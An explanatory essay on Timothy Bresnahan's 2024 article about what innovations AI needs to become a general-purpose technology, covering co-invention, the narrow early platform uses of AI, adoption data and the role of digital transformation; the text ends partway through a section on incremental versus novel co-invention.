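# Timothy Bresnahan's paper "What Innovation Paths for AI to Become a GPT?"

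## What makes a technology general-purpose

A general-purpose technology (GPT) is one that firms in many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that makes invention in those sectors more productive. The usual examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Timothy Bresnahan examines what it would take for artificial intelligence to become one in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (*Journal of Economics & Management Strategy*, 2024). He writes in the abstract that the early commercial uses of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, that comparable uses throughout the economy would bring a growth boom, and that getting there will take some new innovations.

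Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the concept of a general-purpose technology (GPT) in a 1995 article. Bresnahan is Landau Professor in Technology and the Economy, Emeritus, at Stanford, according to his profile at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. He once ran the Stanford Computer Industry Project and was chief antitrust economist at the US Justice Department, according to an older official biography, *Timothy Bresnahan Bio*. This account of his argument is based on the 2024 article's abstract, other authors' descriptions of the article, and his related work.

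In the paper's title, "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology, an economists' term, and it has that meaning below. In "ChatGPT", the letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of language model. Bresnahan uses "AI technologies" (AITs) to mean the statistical prediction and learning tools that firms have used commercially since about 2010.

### The 1995 definition

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General-Purpose Technologies*, defined a GPT by its pervasiveness, its inherent potential for technical improvement, and what they called innovational complementarities. Pervasiveness means that many different industries, the "application sectors", use the technology to make their own products. Potential for improvement means that the technology can keep getting better or cheaper long after its first sale. Most of the theory depends on innovational complementarity, which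 means that a better general technology raises the return to inventing applications, and better applications raise the return to improving the technology.

The electric motor shows how this works. Older factories ran on a single steam engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. Suppose a manufacturer brings out a smaller, cheaper motor. Factory owners can now profit from designing plants with a motor on each machine and the machines arranged in the order of the work. That design is an invention too, though it involves no new electrical engineering, and owners who adopt it want more and better motors. The manufacturer's next improvement will therefore earn more than the last one did, which makes it more likely to happen, and it will make further factory redesign worthwhile. The gains from the redesign can be much larger than the gains from the motor. *Engines of Power* (2021)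 recounts that the main productivity benefits of factory electrification arrived only after plants had switched to driving machines individually.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, treat this loop between producing and using industries as what distinguishes GPTs from other useful technologies. Inventors in most fields run into diminishing returns, but with a GPT, progress on each side keeps giving the other new reasons to invent.

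### Why markets supply too little of it

The same loop creates an incentive problem, since inventors on each side pay for their own inventions but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement to a general technology would cost its inventor 10 and be worth 6 to each of two application sectors. The total benefit is 12, so the improvement is worth making. But the inventor has to sell it at a price that leaves the buyers some of that benefit. If the inventor receives half of the 12, they would spend 10 to get 6, so they don't make the improvement.

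More generally, suppose an improvement costs *C* and gives each of *n* sectors a gain of *v*, and the inventor captures a share *s* of the gains. The improvement is worth making if *nv* > *C*, but the inventor makes it only if *snv* > *C*. With the numbers above, the improvement is worth making if two sectors benefit, but the inventor won't make it unless at least four do.

Giving the inventor a bigger share does little to solve the problem. With a five-sixths share, the inventor in the example would just break even, and each sector would keep a gain of 1. But firms in those sectors must do their own inventing before they can use the technology, and a gain of 1 would not pay for much of it. Giving either side a larger share to encourage its inventing reduces the other side's reward for inventing.

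A further failure can occur among the users. If three sectors have applications ready, the inventor would collect 9 from an improvement, which is too little to justify making it. Firms in a fourth sector could develop an application for 4. Their payments would raise the inventor's receipts to 12, and the improvement would go ahead. But these firms would keep only 3 of their gain of 6, which is less than the 4 they would spend, so they stay out. They avoid a loss of 1, but the other three sectors each miss a gain of 3 and the inventor misses a gain of 2. Firms in every sector are best off if somebody else moves first. A joint contract could in principle fix this, but it would have to commit firms in unrelated industries to a price for something that nobody has yet invented.

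A technology may therefore have everything it needs to become general-purpose and still spread slowly, or stay limited for a long time to the few uses where it is already profitable.

### Co-invention

In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) named the inventing that users do "co-invention", to distinguish it from the original invention of the technology. They described it as users making a technology more valuable through their own experimentation and discovery. When a bank buys a computer system, it has to decide what the output is for, whose job changes, who reports to whom and which old procedure stops. Bresnahan and Greenstein count those decisions as technical progress because the economic definition covers anything that gets more or better output from the same inputs.

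Bresnahan and Greenstein's evidence came from a change in business computing. Around 1990, large organisations could begin to replace mainframes, the central machines that ran their payrolls and reservation systems, with "client/server" networks, in which personal computers share the work with larger machines. Technologists expected a quick switch. The study followed American establishments from 1989 to 1994, starting with 12,545 that had a mainframe in 1989. Its data covered close to 60 per cent of the country's mainframe users.

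The sites with the most complicated systems were the last to switch from mainframes to servers, as would be expected if the cost of co-invention governed the timing. In a popular trade-press account, these sites were the unhappiest with their mainframes and had the most to gain, so they should have switched first. Sites that mainly did scientific calculation, where few other people's jobs depended on the machine, switched early. At sites with simple software, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of software written by the site's own staff lengthened the expected wait before the first server by less than 3 per cent. At sites that also relied on complex database and communications tools, the same increase lengthened the wait by 10 to 15 per cent. Insurers, banks and state and local governments started and finished late.

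Complexity raises the cost because a system with many users is tied to jobs, hierarchies and dealings with customers, so a change in one place forces changes in others. Peculiarity raises it because an organisation that does things in its own way can find no vendor's product that fits and no similar organisation to copy. A software maker can spread the cost of one design over tens of millions of copies, whereas an insurer's reworked claims procedure may be useful only to that insurer. Imitation might still have helped if the organisations with the most at stake had gone first. But the easy sites went first, and Bresnahan and Greenstein suspected that much of what those sites learned was of no use to the hard ones.

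The researchers inferred the cost of co-invention from the mix of software at each site and did not measure it directly. Their claim that the slowest sites had the most to gain in the long run also rests on their judgement of the benefits, which they did not measure. Few sites had retired their last mainframe by 1994, so the evidence on finishing a switch is weaker than the evidence on starting one. The study did, however, test co-invention against rival explanations. Close ties to a mainframe vendor delayed the start of a switch but did not clearly delay its end, which counts against the idea that vendors had locked their customers in. Heavy use of in-house software followed the same pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that computer departments successfully resisted the switch to protect their own position. This pattern also suggests that co-invention costs delay a technology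 more than they block it.

Bresnahan expected computers to take longer than electricity had, because offices, unlike factories, do not resemble one another. He told Stanford News in 1996 that making aeroplanes and making bicycles are "more alike than, say, Wal-Mart and Stanford are alike".

Agrawal and colleagues accept that co-invention is important but think the literature has focused too much on costs. They revisit a study by Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein of internet use at 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Advanced internal systems, which take expertise to set up, were more common in big cities, as one would expect if co-invention is cheaper where skilled people are plentiful. Email and web browsing were more common in less populated places, where firms had more to gain from cheap communication with the outside. This argument seems right, and it qualifies the 1996 result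 without overturning it. Adoption depends on the benefits when a technology needs little co-invention, but the benefits may not be enough when it needs a lot. Agrawal and colleagues also cite work by Dranove and co-authors on electronic medical records, which found that hospitals without a large local pool of health-IT workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption.

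Co-invention with AI can be unglamorous. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes how the consultancy KPMG applied an AI assistant from the software company SAP to its own records of past software migrations, about two hundred thousand pages. Competitors can buy the same assistant, but they can't buy those records. KPMG didn't train a model; its work was to choose which documents were worth giving to the assistant. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day.

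### What fails the test

A useful definition of a general-purpose technology must exclude some important inventions, and Baily and colleagues use the light bulb as an example. Nearly all work needs light, so the bulb spread to workplaces everywhere and raised productivity through better visibility and fewer accidents. Once everyone had bulbs, output per hour stayed permanently higher, but its growth fell back to the old rate, because a lit workshop did not in general lead its owner to invent a new way of working. The dynamo, which generated the current, did lead to such inventions, including the decentralised factory. Baily and colleagues admit in a note that the bulb had some knock-on effects too, since demand for lighting helped bring about central power stations, but it did not produce a long series of them.

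Wide use alone does not make a technology general-purpose. *Engines of Power* gives the example of the screw. Almost every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together, so their uses vary very little. Profit is not enough either. A tool can be very profitable for a few firms, as AI was early on for the large digital platforms, without giving anyone elsewhere a reason to invent.

### Why the question about AI is partly about users

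Many economists now conclude that AI has the three features. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds all three conditions satisfied. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, write more cautiously that generative AI "appears to exhibit" the features, although productivity gains may take time and will depend on policy. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, call the evidence suggestive.

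*Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, had earlier objected that language models do not meet Lipsey and Carlaw's rival definition of a GPT, which requires a single, recognisable generic technology. The objection does not apply to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition, because their three features include no such requirement, and Bresnahan himself refers to AI technologies in the plural.

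Of the three features, improvement is visible among the technology's producers. Baily and colleagues calculate that the price of computing power on graphics processors fell by an average of 24 per cent a year between 2007 and 2024. AI models have also improved very quickly. Pervasiveness and innovational complementarity are facts about the application sectors, so establishing them requires looking at what insurers, hospitals and manufacturers have invented with the technology, which tests of a model can't show. A more capable model raises the potential return to co-invention, but whether anyone undertakes it also depends on what it costs them and how much of the gain they keep.

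AI can do some of the co-inventing itself, such as writing the software that connects an old system to a new one, and a capable enough model might do the rest. Technologists had a similar hope for client/server computing, which they expected to let business people program their own applications. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that the difficulty lay mostly in changing the organisation around the machine. AI may help with that as well, but this too is something to find out from the users.

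Part of the disagreement is over the definition of a GPT. The 1995 article defined GPTs by their "potential for pervasive use", so AI could qualify today, before most firms have done much with it. In the 2024 abstract, Bresnahan asks what would let AI technologies become general-purpose across many commercial sectors, which implies that they are not yet general-purpose. This stricter usage better suits a question about growth, since unused potential adds nothing to output. It also fits Castellacci's description of the 2024 article, in which the bottlenecks that determine whether AI becomes a GPT lie in co-invention rather than in the technology itself.

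## Why early commercial AI was profitable but narrow

Bresnahan begins his 2024 article with where AI first made money. He writes in the abstract that early use, "both commercial and with technical customers", occurred where success did not require digital transformation, or rebuilding a firm's processes, data and organisation around digital systems. According to Baily and colleagues, the article describes machine learning at Amazon, Facebook, Google and Netflix. These companies already dealt with their customers through software, so they could add machine learning without first rebuilding the business.

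Technical customers have a different advantage. Bresnahan and Yin (2017), in *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies in the Workplace Today*, point out that when programmers write software for other programmers, the inventor and the customer have little trouble communicating about what to invent or how to use it. Such software therefore advances faster than software for whole organisations, but only a small part of the workforce uses it.

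### Matching engines and user interfaces

Bresnahan's 2021 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects*, had already described how the early applications worked. According to its summary, the large-scale uses fall into two groups, user interfaces and engines that match consumers with products, and account for hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue.

Ad targeting is a matching problem. In a simple version, when someone opens a page, software estimates the chance that this person will click on each available ad and multiplies it by what the advertiser pays for a click. An ad with a 2 per cent chance and a payment of $1 is worth 2 cents, so the software shows it instead of an ad with a 0.5 per cent chance and a payment of $3, which is worth 1.5 cents. The estimates come from records of past clicks. Product recommendation works in much the same way, with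 the profit on a sale in place of the advertiser's payment. A user interface turns what a person says or types into a form software can act on, as when Amazon's voice assistant Alexa recognises a spoken request for a song.

A small improvement in matching can be extremely profitable for the few companies that operate at large scale, but hardly worth making for everyone else. Suppose better predictions raise the share of ads that people click from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and each click pays 50 cents. A platform that shows a billion ads a day gains a million clicks, or $500,000 a day, about $180 million a year. A site that shows a million ads a day gains about $180,000 a year, which might not pay for the engineers.

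These profits are a poor guide to how much the applications contributed to economic growth. At the Technology Policy Institute's August 2024 panel in Aspen, *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Bresnahan said he would not have picked Facebook ads as the first prediction problem to solve if the goal were growth. Ads came first because they were the most privately valuable and the most visible prediction problem.

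### More capital in the same tasks

According to the 2021 chapter, the big AI applications involved "capital deepening" at the level of the task, which means that firms put more capital into a task, in this case computers, software and data. This differs from the common picture of automation, in which a machine takes over a task that a person used to do. No company could have paid people to choose an ad for each visitor billions of times a day. Software was already making that choice by cruder rules, and machine learning improved it.

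Machines did replace labour, but at the level of the system. An assistant in a bookshop recommends books, takes payment and tidies the shelves. Amazon built another way of selling books, with a website, warehouses and recommendation software, and many customers moved to it. Bookselling as a whole then needed fewer shop assistants for each book sold, even though no machine took over a single task, such as recommending books, from the assistants in the shop.

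Bresnahan adds that the qualities of the output drive this kind of substitution at least as much as cost does. An online bookshop offers a much larger selection and never closes, so customers might prefer it even at the same price. Bresnahan and Yin made a similar point about cash machines, which let people withdraw money when the bank was closed or far away. Demand for bank tellers did not fall, because tellers moved to more valuable work such as selling other services.

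Managers who want to imitate the platforms could easily make the mistake of looking for employees' tasks that AI can take over, which the platforms did not do. The chapter dates from 2021, however, and its claim about tasks may not hold for generative AI, which can now draft text and write code that employees used to write.

Bresnahan sees the largest impact of AI in consumer-oriented, mass-market production, distribution and marketing. In *The Business Revolution*, the introduction to the journal issue that contains his paper, Halaburda, Prince and colleagues (2024) also observe that the first firms to gain an advantage from data tended to be in industries that sell to consumers.

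### Why the platforms could skip the rebuilding

An online shop has records of what each visitor looked at, ignored and bought. Software assembles the page, so engineers can change the part that picks the products without changing the rest. They can show the new version to some visitors and the old one to others, and soon learn which sells more.

A hospital that wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments has far more co-invention to do than the shop, though the prediction itself may be no harder. It may first have to combine records from several incompatible systems. Then somebody has to act on the predictions, by phoning patients or overbooking a clinic, and that changes the work of receptionists, nurses and doctors.

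Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) model part of this difference in *Artificial intelligence adoption and system-wide change*. In their model, relying on AI makes decisions vary more, which causes problems for organisations whose tasks interact. A shop can show each visitor different products without anyone else in the company adjusting, but a factory that varies its daily output to follow a sales forecast also has to vary its staffing and parts orders.

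### Cheap mistakes

At the Aspen panel, Bresnahan gave another reason why the first uses were narrow. He said all AI since about 2010 is statistical, so it will produce false positives and false negatives, which confined the first high-value applications to low-stakes cases. His example was the choice of four products that Amazon shows a shopper, who buys something else if the software chooses badly.

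Suppose a system makes a million decisions and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. If each of the 50,000 errors costs one cent, as a poor product suggestion might, the total cost is $500. If each costs $10,000, as a wrongly approved loan might, the total is $500 million. Greater accuracy alone would reduce that to $500 only if the system made no more than one error in every 20 million decisions.

An AI system is worth using only if *b* > *ec*, where *b* is the benefit per decision before counting errors, *e* is the share of decisions it gets wrong and *c* is the cost of each error. If 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, the benefit per decision must exceed a twentieth of a cent when an error costs one cent, and $500 when an error costs $10,000. AI can still be worth using when errors are expensive, because the benefit may be high too. People also make mistakes, and if they get 8 per cent of the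 same decisions wrong, a system that gets 5 per cent wrong reduces the losses.

A firm can also reorganise the work so that errors do less harm. Bresnahan called this "real invention" and said that a lot of it was happening, but not enough. Carol Corrado, an economist at the Conference Board, a business research organisation, gave the panel an example from Siemens. Factory software first advised workers when to change the setting of a dial, and the workers decided whether to do so. Siemens compared the advice with the workers' decisions, and let the software turn the dial only after finding that its advice was right 99.9 per cent of the time. This took years for a single dial, and Bresnahan added that it takes decades across the economy.

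### How many firms used AI

In *AI adoption in America* (2024), McElheran, Li and colleagues measured how far AI had spread before the current generation of tools. They used the 2018 Annual Business Survey, which the US Census Bureau and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics sent to about 850,000 firms, with a response rate of 69 per cent. The main sample has 447,000 firms and, after weighting, represents more than 4 million. The survey asked whether firms used machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition or automated guided vehicles in producing goods or services.

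In 2017, only 5.8 per cent of firms used any of the AI technologies that McElheran and colleagues studied, and another 1.1 per cent were testing one. Machine learning, the most common, was used by 2.9 per cent. But most firms with more than 5,000 employees used some AI, and over a quarter of the largest used it intensively. When firms are weighted by number of employees, adoption rises to 18.2 per cent. Within the same industry and state, firms in the top 1 per cent by employment were almost 9 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms of below-median size.

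The figures are a baseline and a poor guide to the present. A newer Census survey, which Anthropic (2025) cites, put adoption at 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 and 9.7 per cent in August 2025. It covers use in the previous two weeks, so the lower 2023 figure does not mean that use fell after 2017.

Manufacturing and information led, with about 12 per cent of firms in each using AI, compared with about 4 per cent in retail and construction. The low figure for retail fits Bresnahan's account well, even though product recommendation is a retail application, because the typical retailer is a shop, not a company like Amazon. Healthcare is harder to fit because mistakes there can have serious consequences, yet more than 23 per cent of medical and diagnostic laboratories and 19 per cent of physicians' offices used AI. The survey did not cover what the technologies were used for. However, voice recognition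 was most common in healthcare and legal services, so many of these healthcare users may have been dictating notes, which they could check before anyone relied on them. That would make them users of an interface, the second of Bresnahan's two groups.

On the Aspen panel, Bresnahan described American use of AI as "extremely deep and extremely narrow". He counted "a couple of dozen companies" with stunningly impressive commercial applications and named Meta and Alphabet as the two biggest. About 6 per cent of companies had an AI application that management had heard of, and in the rest somebody was experimenting with a language model.

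His 6 per cent is close to the survey's 2017 figure, which was seven years old by then. His figure of a couple of dozen is his own estimate, and the survey cannot confirm it. In the survey, 2.2 per cent of firms used AI in more than a quarter of their production, which would be close to 90,000 firms nationally. Most of them surely did nothing comparable to Google's ad system. Bresnahan was describing the size of the gains, and a firm can use AI in much of its work but gain only a little from it.

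### Can other firms copy the platforms?

If the platforms succeeded because of conditions few other firms share, we can learn little from their profits about what AI could earn elsewhere. Bresnahan clearly thinks the example is worth following, since he promises "tremendous strategic gains" in the 2024 abstract to firms that successfully emulate the early applications. But he told the panel that the most successful users were large and almost purely digital before AI arrived and, crediting the Census research, that the moderately successful 6 per cent had also been through a digital transformation first.

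That research supports him only in part. Firms that kept at least one type of information in digital form were 2 percentage points more likely to use AI, and firms that bought cloud computing services were 5 points more likely. The study has only one year of survey data on technology, so it can show a correlation but not which came first. Digitisation alone was also not enough. About 65 per cent of firms held some information digitally, a much weaker condition than digital transformation, but few of them used AI. Finance, insurance and real estate ranked high in digitisation, yet fewer than 6 per cent of firms in those industries had adopted AI.

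McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found, in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, that prior productivity did not predict the use of AI. They take this as a sign that organisational readiness is a key barrier. The finding also counts against the idea that early users were simply the better-run firms.

Corrado told the panel that even a fully digital firm would find it hard to copy an application built on proprietary data. Companies can copy the technology almost for free, she said, but each competitor has to amass the data again at its own expense. A retailer could learn exactly how Amazon's recommendation software works and still lack the purchase histories that make the recommendations good.

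Imitation is easier where the data are open or shared. Corrado said Uber built its business on public transport data, so Lyft could follow by writing its own software. Lenders share the information behind credit scores, and the vehicle-history service Carfax attaches public accident records to individual cars. But "you can't copy somebody's supply chain", Corrado said. This seems right, and it suggests that the platforms' success is harder to repeat than the abstract's emphasis on digital transformation alone would suggest.

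The general method also works in other fields, though. Michael Rosenbaum, another panellist, founded Arena Analytics, which predicts how people will perform in particular jobs. He said 16 per cent of the US healthcare labour market was on its platform. This is a prediction problem like ad targeting, but the platforms' own data would be of little use for it, and Arena had to assemble its own. Bresnahan replied that he wished there were another 200 such companies. He said people were finding new uses for prediction, but these were spreading very slowly.

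The advantage of the early users may also be temporary. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, model an economy in which using AI carries a fixed cost and requires data and energy. The model predicts that as adoption rises from a low level, large users will gain market share because they can spread the fixed cost over more sales. Once adoption is high enough, it predicts that new and smaller adopters will enter and take some of that share back. This second stage depends on smaller firms being able to obtain and afford the data they need.

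## The innovations needed for wider use

Most firms lack the platforms' data and their history of doing business through software, so they need another way to get comparable gains. Bresnahan argues in his 2024 abstract that this will take new innovations, and that every innovation path to wider use includes digital transformation as a key step. If he is right, the growth boom cannot come until firms do the rebuilding that the early users could skip. This premise about digital transformation is the most demanding in his argument, and it does not follow from the fact that the early uses needed none. There may be other profitable uses that need no rebuilding and that nobody has found yet. To rule that out, Bresnahan has to examine the paths themselves, which he divides into those that have stalled, those under way and those that might come later. The abstract gives no examples of any group.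 He described several routes to wider use at the Technology Policy Institute's Aspen panel in August 2024, but he did not assign them to these groups.

Some uses need no rebuilding, such as when employees use a language model on their own initiative. Bresnahan told the panel that people found such uses productive, but he considered them shallow. He said that if the shallow uses became like the deep ones, the result could be one of the greatest productivity revolutions of all time, but he doubted whether that could happen fast. In Halaburda and colleagues' similar reading of the article, AI may lead to dramatic productivity growth, but there are several reasons to be sceptical of quick, radical change.

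### Why digital transformation is slow

Buying an AI model for a hospital is different from rebuilding the hospital's work around it. England's National Health Service is funding 12 of its networks to introduce AI for chest imaging, according to the programme's evaluation plan, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*. The researchers say evidence is still limited on how such tools work in practice, including their cost and how staff and patients experience them.

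Suppose a hospital buys software that marks chest X-rays showing possible cancer. Before the purchase, a patient waits 5 days for a radiologist to read the X-ray, 10 days for a more detailed scan and 7 days to see a specialist, 22 days in total. The software moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, which cuts the first wait to 1 day and the total to 18. If the hospital also reserves scanner time for these patients and books the specialist as soon as the scan is ordered, the later waits might fall to 2 days and 3 days, bringing the total to 6. The software alone saves 4 days, and the change in workflow might save another 12. But the reserved scanner time comes from other patients, so somebody has to decide who will wait longer.

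The hospital also has to rebuild its data. The software may need a patient's earlier X-rays to tell an old scar from a new shadow, and those may be in another hospital's archive. Its results have to appear on the screen where radiologists already work. Someone also has to decide who is responsible for a missed tumour if the software passes an X-ray as clear and nobody looks at it again, and who checks that the software still works after the hospital replaces its X-ray machines.

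These changes are slow partly because each depends on the others. The hospital can't order scans on the software's advice until a doctor accepts responsibility for them. A sensible doctor will want to know how often the software is wrong, and the hospital can't find that out until it connects the software to its records of patients' outcomes. Halaburda and colleagues name trust and workflow integration as the issues that AI raises for doctors' work, and say neither is unique to healthcare.

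A firm that built its own model would still have to make all of these changes. A hospital with its own excellent X-ray model, for example, would need to reorganise its scanner bookings. Castellacci distinguishes firms that build AI they could have bought from firms that find new uses for AI made by others. Building AI mainly takes specialised staff and computing infrastructure, whereas finding new uses for it takes organisational capacity and knowledge of the field.

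People who can do the reorganising are scarce. Bresnahan told the panel that there was a "gigantic shortage of super smart people", meaning people in ordinary companies, not IT specialists. When the moderator asked whether AI would move from prediction into judgement, Bresnahan called that an organisational problem and said such problems are slow to solve.

Earlier rebuilding does seem to help firms rebuild later. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found that firms which had invested in remote work and other digital capabilities were more likely to adopt generative AI when their work was suited to it. The paper measured adoption by whether job advertisements mentioned generative AI skills and tools, which shows that a firm wants to use the technology but not that the firm has changed how it works.

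### When changing one task is enough

Some uses of AI don't require a large reorganisation. In the same journal issue as Bresnahan's article, Agrawal and colleagues ask when a firm can adopt AI for a single task and when it has to change the system around the task. They conclude that it depends on whether the firm's decisions interact.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, an earlier draft of the article, use the example of a retailer with two decisions to make: what to recommend to a customer and what to stock. A correct recommendation is worth α by itself, and stock that matches the recommendation is worth γ by itself. In some businesses, however, the decisions are valuable only if both are right, and then they are worth β, which is larger than α + γ. The share *m* measures how modular the business is, meaning how far each decision pays off regardless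 of the other. The retailer's return is

*m* × (α if the recommendation is right + γ if the stock matches) + (1 − *m*) × (β if both are true).

Without AI, the retailer recommends its most popular product to everyone. This recommendation is right with probability ρ, and the stock manager always knows what to order. The AI is assumed to be perfectly accurate, so its recommendation is always right but varies from customer to customer. A stock manager who doesn't know what the AI has recommended can do no better than order the most popular product, which matches the recommendation only with probability ρ. The retailer can fix this by telling the stock manager whenever the recommendation changes, at a cost of *c* per message.

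Suppose α is 4, γ is 2, β is 10, *c* is 1 and the popular product is right half the time. The returns are then:

| | Each decision pays off separately (*m* = 1) | Both must be right (*m* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 5 |
| AI, stock manager not told | 5 | 5 |
| AI, stock manager told | 5.5 | 9.5 |

Using AI only for recommending is worth 1 to the modular retailer and nothing to the retailer whose decisions must both be right. In general, it adds *m*(1 − ρ)(α − γ), so it adds value only if the business is at least partly modular, the popular choice is sometimes wrong, and a better recommendation is worth more than the mismatches it causes. When messages also tell the stock manager what the AI recommends, the modular retailer gains 1.5 from AI and messages together, while the other retailer gains 4.5.

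The draft uses Amazon as its example of a modular business. A shopper may buy a recommended product that isn't the best match because it is in stock and convenient, so having the right stock is valuable even when the recommendation is poor. The clothing service StitchFix chooses clothes for customers and sends them out. It gets nothing for buying and shipping clothes that customers return, so it has to coordinate its choices with its stock. The draft's example of a business where AI adds nothing is the Book of the Month Club, which began sending every subscriber the same book in 1926, because the popular choice was usually right.

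Some hospital uses of AI are modular too. A doctor can dictate notes to a computer without anyone else changing how they work. The X-ray software is closer to StitchFix, because marking a patient as urgent helps little if the scanner department carries on as before.

In their draft, Agrawal and colleagues also disagree with Bresnahan about how organisations should be rebuilt. By their account of his earlier work, he expected AI to spread mainly among modular organisations and to reach others only if they became modular. In their model, this is right for firms that can't improve communication, but firms that can improve it easily do better by tying their decisions more closely together. The published abstract keeps this conclusion, though it refers to interdependence instead of modularity.

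The model supports Bresnahan's larger point that many firms must change more than one task, but it probably makes the change look too easy. The only coordination cost it includes is a charge for each message. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that building a new organisational structure takes time and helps explain why general-purpose technologies spread slowly, but the model leaves out the cost of building one, which would be most of the cost for the hospital.

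### Three routes Bresnahan described in 2024

Each of the routes Bresnahan described at the Aspen panel would make part of this rebuilding easier or less risky. He spoke in August 2024, after the article had come out, so his remarks may differ from the article.

One route is to redesign applications so that errors matter less, since AI's mistakes had confined its most valuable early uses to low-stakes decisions. Carol Corrado gave the panel an example from customer support, in which a company feeds its product manuals into a language model that answers customers' questions from them. The company also trains the model to report when it can't find an answer and pass the customer to an expert. The model still makes mistakes, but on a narrower range of questions. Bresnahan was unsure whether enough of this invention would happen in the 2020s.

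AI could also spread more widely if suppliers did more of the work. Bresnahan wanted AI to reach companies without "87 really smart" IT people, through cloud computing and enterprise software, the programs that firms buy to run their sales, accounts and other operations. He said that people at Salesforce, a sales software company, were working day and night to make AI easier to use.

This could remove much of the technical work. But Halaburda and colleagues cite a study by Hoffreumon and co-authors, which found that ready-made AI software was already a common choice and that, in every sector except IT, buying software and developing it in-house tended to go together. If ready-made software were enough on its own, firms that bought it would probably do less development themselves. Shane Greenstein, Bresnahan's co-author on co-invention, made a related point about cloud computing in the Technology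 Policy Institute's *Shane Greenstein on Co-Invention and the Geography of AI Innovation* (2024). He said that a firm that moves to the cloud still has to employ people who know how to use it, though far fewer than if it ran everything itself.

Bresnahan's remaining route is to use generative AI as an "access technology", which would let more people use the systems a company already has. He compared it with the graphical user interface, the windows and icons that replaced typed commands on personal computers. He said the PC was moderately valuable when people used it for individual productivity applications. In the 1990s, the graphical interface let anybody use a PC, and PCs gave many people access to larger systems. He said this contributed to that decade's rise in economic growth, but gave no figure.

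The comparison between generative AI and the graphical interface fits Bresnahan's argument about digital transformation. A graphical interface could make a company's ordering system easier to use, but the company needed to have that system first. Similarly, a language model can let a nurse ask in plain English which patients are likely to miss appointments, but only after someone has combined the records and built a system to make the predictions. Generative AI may therefore greatly raise the return to digital transformation without replacing it.

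Bresnahan hoped that easier access would especially help less-educated workers. He said that many people who did badly in high school could take responsibility for the output of their job instead of just following narrow instructions, but companies underuse and underpay them. If generative AI helped companies get significantly more value from these workers, both growth and the distribution of income would improve. Rosenbaum, the founder of Arena Analytics, said that interpreting the company's predictions about job candidates used to require a good grasp of mathematics. With a language model as the interface, a hospital worker who draws blood could question the predictions.

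Rosenbaum also had figures from a programme that uses AI predictions to find people who would make excellent software engineers after training. The people it selected had an average income of $25,000 in their last job before selection and $98,000 five years later, and half had no college degree. This suggests that employers overlook capable people. However, the programme selected people of unusual promise, and using AI to find them is different from using it to help ordinary workers do more.

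Later data on AI use inside companies are encouraging about access. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. All five researchers are OpenAI employees or worked for it as paid contractors. In 1,764 organisations, six months after adoption, employees across job functions and levels of seniority were using ChatGPT Enterprise, and early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. But early-career office workers are not the people Bresnahan had in mind, and message counts don't measure whether a company has reorganised anything. Chatterji and colleagues write that the long-run value will depend on whether scattered individual use develops into organisational capabilities.

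### Was ChatGPT a tipping point?

Rosenbaum thought the other panellists were underestimating how much had already changed. He saw ChatGPT as a tipping point because it gave people without technical skills access to technologies that had existed for years. As evidence, he cited Arena's sales cycle, the time from identifying a potential customer to signing a contract. It took eight months in 2022 but had averaged 64 days since the last quarter of 2023.

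Rosenbaum sells AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the figures are specific and the change is large. They seem to show that customers had become much more willing to buy. However, they come from one company, and a sales cycle ends when the customer signs. In the hospital example, the 4-day saving becomes available at that point, and work on the other 12 days begins. A faster sale lets digital transformation start sooner but does not necessarily shorten it.

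Bresnahan did not dispute the figures, but replied that he wished for another 200 companies like Arena. If ChatGPT was a tipping point, such companies should soon have appeared in many industries, and he did not think they were appearing fast enough.

### Many small improvements or a few new services

Even if many more firms start inventing with AI, the value of what they invent may be very uneven. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin (2025), in *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, divide co-invention into two kinds. Incremental co-invention improves an existing business at low cost and with little uncertainty, as when a newspaper builds an app. Novel co-invention creates a new product or service, with high costs, uncertain results and potentially very large returns. *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (2025), written by one of the three for Digitopoly, gives the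 example of Netflix, which took more than seven years to find a reliable way to move from mailing DVDs to streaming.

The model predicts that when similar firms make incremental improvements, each gains in proportion to its existing business and none makes a sudden large gain. If an app adds 3 per cent, a newspaper with 100,000 readers gains 3,000 and one with 10,000 gains 300. Bresnahan and colleagues tested this by comparing the audiences of more than 2,000 American radio stations and about 100 newspapers in 1993 with their online audiences in 2013. The radio results fitted the prediction, which suggests that no station had succeeded with anything novel. But larger newspapers gained more than their proportional share.

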